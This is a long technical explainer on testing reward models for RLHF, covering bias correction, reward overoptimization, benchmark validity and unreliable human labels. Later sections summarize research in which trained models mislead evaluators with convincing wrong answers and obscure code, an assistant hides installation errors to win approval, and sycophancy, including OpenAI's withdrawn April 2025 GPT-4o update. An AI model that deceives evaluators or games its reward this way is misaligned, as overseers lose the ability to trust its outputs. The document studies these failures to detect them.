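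A change in the prompts can cause the same problem, but it does not always affect both methods. Suppose the 20,000 new prompts are harder and people prefer the new assistant on only half of them, while the model's error rates stay the same. The new assistant's win rate is then 53% according to the model, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives exactly 50%. Prediction-powered inference gives 65%, because it starts from the human win rate on the old prompts. In practice, harder prompts would probably change the error rates too, and then neither method would be reliable.

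The labelled pairs must also be a random sample of the pairs the team wants to know about. If the team sends annotators only the pairs with nearly equal scores, it will measure the model where it is least accurate. The model might be right on 58% of the pairs where people chose the new assistant and 54% of the others. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then give (0.587 + 0.54 − 1)/0.12, or 106%. The team would notice the mistake because this result is impossible, but a less extreme selection would give a wrong answer that looked plausible.

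Reusing the training comparisons causes a similar error that is harder to notice. A model that has partly memorized its training labels might agree with 82% of the labels that favour the new assistant and 76% of the rest. These rates give a corrected win rate of 60%, close to the uncorrected 58.7%, so the team might conclude that its model has almost no bias.

To avoid these failures, the team can draw a few hundred prompts at random from all those it cares about and have annotators compare the current assistants' answers. If it wants more labels for one type of prompt, it can sample each type separately and weight the results by how common each type is. It needs a new sample whenever it changes an assistant or the prompts. Each sample will include enough human labels to estimate the win rate directly, so the reward model will mainly make that estimate slightly more precise.

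## Testing the reward model as a target for optimization

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning use the reward model's scores to determine which responses users see, whereas in the tests so far the scores had no effect on which responses people judged. A reward model that scores most responses accurately can still be wrong about the ones it selects.

### Why selecting high scores also selects errors

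If a response's score equals its true quality plus an error, a response can score highest because its quality is high or because its error is. The highest-scoring of 16 responses is therefore probably better than average, but its score is probably also higher than its true quality. Drawing more responses increases both the quality and the error of the highest-scoring one.

The calculation is simplest if quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The share of pairs that the model ranks correctly then determines the correlation ρ between score and quality:

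ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − ½)).

Under equal noise, the hypothetical team's model picks the truly better response in 76% of pairs, so the correlation ρ between its scores and true quality is sin(0.26π), or 0.73. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of 16 responses with a perfect scorer would therefore raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations on average, while choosing with the team's model would raise it by 0.73 × 1.77 = 1.29.

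| True accuracy | Correlation | Gain, best-of-4 | Gain, best-of-16 | Gain, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 68% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 76% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.71 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

The scores rise by more than this. If one standard deviation of quality counts as one point, the response that the team's model selects from 16 scores 2.42 points above average. Only 1.29 points of that are quality, and the other 1.13 are error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule. The real share of any increase in score is

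Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

which equals ρ², or 0.53 here.

Errors of this kind roughly halve the apparent gain, but they can't make responses worse, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. If quality falls as scores rise, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

### Where the calculation fails

Part of the accuracy of the team's reward model may come from detecting the new assistant's style, which doesn't help it choose among 16 answers that all come from that assistant. If accuracy among those answers is only 60%, the best-of-16 gain falls from 1.29 to 0.55 standard deviations.

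In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured reward models' accuracy on responses from a single language model. They sampled 32 responses to each question, checked the answers automatically, and paired right answers with wrong ones. Nine public reward models averaged between 56% and 69% accuracy across five subjects, and none exceeded 59% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

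Quality may not be normally distributed either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. For all four prompts, the scores from a large reward model had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. With few outstanding responses to find, choosing with even a perfect scorer would improve quality less than the table suggests.

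Rare but large errors are the most dangerous. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw, such as an invented citation, and that the reward model scores these responses above all others, although people consider them the worst. If the model ranks all other pairs correctly, its accuracy is about 98%, because only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed response. But best-of-n selects a flawed response whenever at least one of the n has the flaw, which happens for 15% of prompts at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256.

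The same construction works for any error rate above zero if n is large enough, so low test error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the difference between the best true reward a policy could have achieved and the true reward it did achieve. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't show how common such flaws are.

A guarantee also requires a limit on optimization. If a share ε of responses has the flaw, best-of-n selects a flawed response with probability at most nε, so the flaw must be much rarer than one in n. The team's test pairs include 500 responses from the new assistant. Even if none of them had the flaw, the true share could be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% interval), and best-of-64 would then select a flawed response for 32% of prompts.

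### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the gold model, in place of human judges. It always labelled the higher-scoring response in a pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

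They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement R in gold score approximately followed

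R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both cases, the gold score rises to a peak and then declines while the proxy score keeps rising. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the gold score peak sooner and fall faster. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fitted at n = 60,000.

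The formulas also show how far past the peak optimization can go before the whole gain is lost. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at n = 64, a team would have to draw almost 900,000 responses per prompt to lose the whole gain. The gain is much easier to lose with reinforcement learning. It disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, and without a penalty, distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. By this formula, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would produce responses no better than the initial model's.

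In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, so it did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Starting with a larger policy also made little difference, since the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

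Training proxies on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a loss close to that of random guessing, and optimizing against them achieved little. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes on the same comparisons made no difference. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to do noticeably better than random guessing, though Gao and colleagues say that some of their other internal results contradicted this.

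The hypothetical team has only 1,500 training comparisons, but it does not need to treat 2,000 as a minimum, because its model already ranks 68% of test pairs correctly, well above chance. Today's base models are also much stronger than the GPT-3 models that Gao and colleagues used.

### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size, and Aouad and colleagues looked for one with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used it to select from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

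This peak gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between dataset sizes, compared with 99.0% for a formula based on log M and 80.3% for one based on √M. The first two are too close to tell apart for that proxy, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies when labels were noise-free.

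Under the log M formula, every doubling of the data adds the same improvement, while under the √(log M) formula, each doubling adds slightly less than the last. On the √(log M) curve, going from 1,500 to 3,000 comparisons gives 12% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000, and going from 150,000 to 300,000 gives 10%.

Aouad and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by treating optimization as a search for the largest of many normally distributed values. The largest of m such values is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses. They also prove that a policy with a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Together these limits give

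gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the share of compared responses that would also be suitable answers to a new prompt.

According to this formula, K should grow in step with log M. The policy fails to use everything in the data if it is optimized less than this, and risks exploiting the proxy's errors if it is optimized more. Since best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, n can grow roughly in proportion to M. If n = 16 worked best with 1,500 comparisons, the team could try n = 32 with 3,000. The guarantee in the other direction contains √M instead of M, so the best n could grow more slowly than M.

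The formula does not give the best n for a particular dataset. With p = 1 and M = 1,500, it limits the gain to 4.0 standard deviations, far more than best-of-16 could achieve even with a perfect scorer. A smaller p would lower the limit, but the team has no way to measure p.

The smallest proxy also shows no sign of the 2,000-comparison threshold when labels are noise-free. The ten dataset sizes were evenly spaced in √(log M), so about three were at or below 2,000. If those three had produced no gain and the rest had followed a straight line, the formula would have explained only about 96% of the variation. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels with noise, which changed 33.6% of them, the formula explained about 95% to 96%, so a threshold could have gone undetected.

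A small team should be cautious about applying these results. Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts, while the team's 1,500 comparisons could cover 1,500 prompts. They also used the gold scores to find the best n, which a team without a gold model can't do. They did not train any policies, although they got similar results by reweighting the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning. All the labels were simulated.

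### Whether held-out accuracy predicts the outcome

Frick and colleagues tested the prediction by using human votes to evaluate both the reward models and the language models trained with them. They first measured how well reward models predicted 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, each comparing two of 20 language models. They then used nine of the reward models to label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8,000 prompts. With each set of labels, they trained a separate copy of Llama by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Finally, they put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes on them and three models without this training.

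| Reward model | Accuracy on single votes | Correlation with people's ranking of 20 systems | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
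| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The best one added 38 points, which on the usual Arena scale means people would prefer the trained policy to the original about 55% of the time.

In this table, accuracy on single votes has a correlation of 0.71 with the final score, while the ability to rank the 20 systems has almost no correlation with it. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the systems best but had the lowest accuracy, and training with it did not help. A reward model can rank systems well despite many errors because they cancel out when averaged over thousands of votes, but in training each wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

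Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the trained policies' scores. For accuracy, the correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by the kinds of prompt on which it did worst. Nine reward models are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The policies were trained with DPO, which uses a fixed set of responses drawn before training and so leaves less opportunity for overoptimization than reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues did observe overoptimization on tasks where a program could check the answers. On coding problems, the responses that many reward models selected became less accurate as the number of responses to choose from rose towards 32.

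*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy with their results in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

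The link with reinforcement learning was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an early version of Tülu 3, with the PPO algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built from the same Tülu family as the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately trained on reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
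| Two from the Tülu family, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the first nine reward models, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points but the resulting policies hardly differed, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The benchmark therefore identified bad reward models but could not rank the acceptable ones. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16 selection, but PPO with them barely improved the policy.

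Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's base model. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring public reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's family, instead of using the public model directly. They report the best checkpoint from each training run, so their results don't show how much worse a policy would get if trained for too long.

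A benchmark may predict the outcome of training better if it tests the quality that training is meant to improve. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of responses in which the preferred response meets one user's particular wishes and the rejected response was written to ignore them. The best reward model chose the preferred response in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences do.

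But a correlation higher than that of earlier benchmarks may still be low. Ma and colleagues also used the same lists of user wishes to build the pairs and to judge the optimized responses, which should make the two results agree more. The pairs also test more than how well a response suits a particular user, because people rated the rejected responses lower for general helpfulness too, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones.

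### Why the spread of scores matters

Two reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies, as in the R-Align experiments. One reason may be a difference in how much their scores vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues that Malik and colleagues cite, found that training results depend on this variation as well as on accuracy.

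A formula from Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, helps to show why. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ has a known ideal result, in which the probability of each response is multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is its score, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average gain in true quality q for a prompt is then

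gain = Cov(q, exp(r/λ) / average of exp(r/λ)),

where the covariance and average are taken over responses from the starting policy. If the scores vary little compared with λ, this is approximately

gain ≈ ρ × SD(q) × SD(r) / λ.

A better ranking raises ρ, but the gain also depends on SD(r), the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a policy gives only two answers to the question about cooked rice, each half the time, and λ is 0.4. With scores of 1.3 and 0.5, the ideal policy would give the better answer 88% of the time. With scores of 1.30 and 1.28, it would do so only 51% of the time, although the reward model ranks the answers correctly in both cases.

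If the spread is small for all prompts, the team can reduce λ. Choosing λ is harder when the model's scores vary widely for some prompts and hardly at all for others, because a single λ applies to all of them. A λ low enough to improve responses to the prompts with little spread may cause overoptimization on the rest. The team can check for this without labels by drawing 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and comparing the standard deviations of each prompt's scores. It should repeat the check for every new policy, since the spread depends on the policy's responses.

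A team can also use the exact formula to forecast the result of training. If people rate a sample of the starting policy's responses for quality, the team can substitute those ratings for q and estimate the gain at several values of λ. With a small λ, a few high-scoring responses dominate the estimate, so the team would need many ratings. The forecast is for the best achievable policy. In experiments on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and the related algorithm GRPO stayed well below it.

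### A test with fresh human labels

Neither accuracy nor a gold model can show where overoptimization begins for a particular policy, so the team has to ask people to judge the responses the reward model selects. The following procedure uses best-of-n, which requires no training.

1. Choose 300 prompts that the team has not used to train or test the reward model, and draw 256 responses to each from the current policy.
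2. Score all the responses. For n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, select the highest-scoring of the first n.
3. Have annotators compare the selections for n = 1 and n = 4, in random order and without seeing the scores. If they prefer the larger n, move on to 4 and 16, and so on.
4. Stop when annotators no longer clearly prefer the larger n, and use the smaller one.

In each step, the reward model selects the same response at both values of n for about a quarter of the prompts, which leaves about 225 pairs to label. The table shows how often annotators should choose the response selected at the larger n if the normal model holds and labels are equally noisy on every pair.

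| Step | If accuracy within the policy is 76% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 to 4 | 71% | 58% |
| n = 4 to 16 | 67% | 56% |
| n = 16 to 64 | 64% | 55% |
| n = 64 to 256 | 62% | 54% |

With 225 labels, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and the team has a 90% chance of detecting a true preference of 61% or more. If the reward model is good, the test can detect the improvement at every step. If the reward model's accuracy within the policy is only 60%, the test may stop at the first step even though quality is still rising slowly.

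The team can distinguish slow improvement from none by comparing the selections for n = 1 and n = 64. Annotators should prefer the n = 64 selection about 79% of the time if accuracy within the policy is 76%, and about 64% of the time if accuracy is 60%. Both percentages may be somewhat lower, because annotators will probably disagree more about high-scoring responses that are close in quality. A result near 50% would mean that selection barely improves responses, and one clearly below 50% would mean that it makes them worse.

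The team should also record the average length of the selected responses at each n, along with any other features that raised scores in its controlled edits. If length keeps rising after human preference has levelled off, the reward model is probably selecting for length. The team will learn more about that problem by labelling these responses than by labelling another random batch, because the model's errors matter most in the responses it selects.

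A reward model that passes this test can still be unsuitable for reinforcement learning, as Malik and colleagues' Llama-based models show, so the team has to test the trained policy itself. It can save checkpoints during training and have people compare each one's responses with those of the previous checkpoint, on new prompts each time. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning behave more alike at the same proxy score than at the same KL divergence, so it makes sense to space the checkpoints by equal increases in the proxy score. The team then keeps the last checkpoint that people clearly preferred to the one before it.

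If preference stops rising early, the team can add the new labels to its training data, retrain the reward model and continue from the improved policy. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The team can also average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, averaging brings the result closer to that of a perfect reward model. The benefit will be smaller if all the models learned from the same 1,500 comparisons, because averaging can't remove errors they share.

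## Testing for alignment where human labels can be wrong

The best-of-n test in the previous section shows whether people prefer the responses a reward model selects, but it relies on them to recognize a better response. If they can't, even a reward model at its accuracy ceiling could steer an assistant away from what users want.

### Answers that annotators cannot check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

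People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
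| Answers: reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so a team that relied on fresh human approval would have mistaken this training for a success.

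In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Approval rose by 6.0 points, while wrong verdicts rose by 15.6. If the share of correct answers did not change, evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers, which accounts for about 5 of the 15.6 points.

One programming problem shows how this happens. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. But the untrained model put the faulty step in a separate, readable function, where an evaluator could easily find it. The trained model wrote nested loops that were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on a few simple tests, all of which the program passed.

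Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain their additional mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

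The experiment was limited to two language models with 7 billion parameters each, and evaluators had three minutes to read about 5,000 tokens, which few people can do. The programming reward imitated human checking but wasn't learned from human labels, although its correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The results show that the failure can occur under ordinary training, but not how large it is for stronger models or for evaluators with more time.

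### Work that annotators cannot see

An annotator who can judge everything on the screen may still miss what the assistant did in the background. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, a person forms a belief about what happened from what they observe, then compares responses by their expected value under that belief. The choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

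One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1 to the user, a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −2, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. The annotator sees a log that doesn't mention the program and thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant never tried to install it and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The expected value is

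0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4.

This is better than −1, so the annotator prefers the log with no visible error to the one with a visible error with probability sigmoid(0.6), or 65%. A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of this kind will score the hidden failure above the visible one. It will also do as well as any model can on held-out labels, because the test annotators see the same logs.

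Lang and colleagues name two ways a policy can go wrong when human labels can be wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy increases its apparent reward by making people overestimate its results more than the best policy would. In overjustification, the policy reduces how much people underestimate its results, but lowers the actual reward in doing so. For example, an assistant might fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation succeeded.

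The paper proves that if each situation always produces the same observation, and the policies that look best are not the best ones, then a policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults.

If annotators knew exactly how often the assistant hides errors, their labels would be correct on average. But that rate changes during training, so estimates based on earlier versions of the assistant would be out of date.

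A developer might try to correct for the annotators' beliefs, but the labels may not contain enough information. In the example, the labels show only that a silent log has an average value of −0.4. Values of 0 for not trying and −2 for hiding an error fit this average, but so do −0.5 for not trying and 0 for hiding an error. Under the second set of values, hiding an error is better than showing it, and no number of comparisons between logs can rule those values out.

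Lang and colleagues tried such a correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. They gave the algorithm the simulated person's exact beliefs, which no real team would know.

A team can check whether its human labels are reliable by showing the same 100 pairs to two groups of annotators. One group sees only the final answers, and the other also sees the commands, files and error messages behind them. If the second group often reverses the first group's choices, the original labels are unreliable for that kind of task.

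### Answers that agree with the user

Annotators can also prefer a worse answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or adopt their beliefs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from those differences.

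The regression correctly predicted which response was preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of preference, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. Each feature changed the probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points.

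A small bias in the labels can have a large effect on a policy. If people choose the response that agrees with the user 56% of the time when all else is equal, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that response a score advantage of 0.24. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 then reaches its optimum, the odds of that response over an equally good alternative rise by a factor of exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11.

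When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they added a request for truthful answers to the dialogue that the reward model scored, best-of-n selection gave more truthful responses. The reward model could therefore distinguish many of the truthful answers, but without the request it did not always score them highest. Both people and reward models usually, but not always, preferred a correct answer to a well-written one that confirmed the user's mistake.

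*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that preference labels are only part of the explanation. It re-examined Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and a third dataset with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A general preference for agreement therefore doesn't show that annotators reward agreement with false claims.

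*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares sycophancy at successive stages of training in the SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu families of open models. It attributes most of the sycophancy to pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, and gives preference training a secondary role. If so, a reward model that neither rewards nor penalises agreement would not remove sycophancy that the policy already has. To reduce it, a team would need a reward model that scores false agreement lower.

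### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025, but had to withdraw it because of sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). It began a full rollback on Monday.

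The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran evaluations on fixed datasets and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

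The A/B test could not catch the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal did, namely how users reacted at the time. In its first statement on the rollback, which the software developer Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Its account includes no measurements and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But it documents a case in which the company had evidence from real users, expert testers and offline evaluations, and released a misaligned model because it gave most weight to evidence of immediate approval.

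### Groups that want different things

A reward model can also fail when every label correctly reports what its annotator wants. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when labels depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator is.

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses and a model flexible enough to learn any scores.

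Suppose users ask whether a landlord may keep their deposit. The assistant can give a short answer, a detailed answer or a referral to a lawyer, and two groups of annotators rank these three responses differently.

| Answer | Group 1 (55% of annotators) | Group 2 (45%) | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | First | Third | 55% |
| Detailed | Second | First | 72.5% |
| Referral | Third | Second | 22.5% |

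The reward model will rank the detailed answer first, the short answer second and the referral last. But neither group ranks them in this order, and 55% of annotators prefer the short answer to the detailed one.

Neither overall held-out accuracy nor accuracy within each group would reveal the problem. The model would match 67% of the labels overall and in each group, while the best possible model would match 70% overall. In group 1, the model is always wrong when comparing short responses with detailed ones, and in group 2, when comparing short responses with referrals. The team therefore has to break down the results by group and response type together.

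Annotators can also exploit the voting rule. If everyone in group 1 falsely claimed to prefer a referral to a detailed answer, the detailed answer would win only 45% of its comparisons, and the short answer would come first.

The comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 80% of the students using a college admissions assistant come from high-income families. Most students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and takes 1 point from every other student, including it gains 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

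A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response can detect hidden context, meaning factors that affect the labels but are missing from the model's input. When hidden context matters, differences between the responses' average scores explain a smaller share of the total variation in scores. In a test on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined.

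An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into ignoring its safety training. A model trained on the harmlessness labels alone did so for only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. One version of the new method, which scored each response by the low end of its predicted range, reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points.

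For a cheaper check, the hypothetical team can ask the same annotators to label 100 pairs again a few weeks later. If annotators change their own choices, their disagreement with each other is probably noise. If they repeat their choices but still disagree with each other, they probably want different things, and the team has to decide whose wishes the assistant should follow.

### Preferences that people would reject on reflection

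Suppose a user has just argued with a manager and asks for help with a resignation letter. One response praises the decision and writes the letter. The other writes the letter but suggests waiting a day before sending it. The user prefers the first response that evening, but a week later wishes the assistant had given the second. The label from that evening accurately recorded the user's preference, but it may be a poor guide to what the user values.

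*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the content of human values, because a choice doesn't record the reasons behind it, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. Rational choice theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The paper concludes that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

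Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge such criticism of preference learning but argue that comparisons will remain central, because choosing between two answers takes far less effort than writing an ideal one, and training on these choices has worked surprisingly well. They therefore tried to improve the labels by having a language model judge each training pair ten times and training the reward model to separate the two answers' scores more widely when the judgements agreed. On prompts with several good answers, this raised the reward model's correlation with estimates of majority preference from 0.57 to 0.63. They concede that their method doesn't settle how to treat minority views fairly.

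The two sides disagree mainly about what the labels should be evidence of. Someone still has to judge whether a response meets an agreed standard. Annotators can do that by comparing responses, but they are asked which one better meets the standard, not which one they like. A written standard is also of little use without a test. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but no release test measured it.

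### Expert labels, known answers and later outcomes

The most direct check on annotators is to have better-informed people label some of the same pairs. The hypothetical team could draw 100 of its 500 test pairs at random and give them to experts who can search for sources, run code and take as long as they need. The experts should not see the original labels or the model's scores. Two experts should label each pair so the team can measure how often they agree.

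Suppose the experts reverse 20 of the 100 labels and the reward model matches 68 of the original labels. If the model agrees with the experts on 15 of the 20 reversed pairs, it agrees with them on 78% of all pairs. If it agrees with them on only 5 of the 20, the overall figure is 58%.

This also tests the assumption that annotators make their mistakes independently, which the correction for label noise relied on to put the model's true accuracy at 76%. A result of 58% would mean that the model has learned many of their mistakes. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is 8 to 10 points, small enough to distinguish 58% from 76%. The team should also send the experts some of the responses that best-of-n selects, since convincing errors are more likely among those.

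Expert time is expensive, so the team can add questions with known answers that people often get wrong. Annotators would choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and the team would keep the questions on which most of them chose wrongly. It would then confirm the result with a second group, because some questions would otherwise be selected by chance. A reward model whose scores are unrelated to correctness should choose correctly about half of the time. If it chooses correctly in only 30 of 100 cases, it has probably learned the same misconceptions as the annotators, either from their labels or from pretraining.

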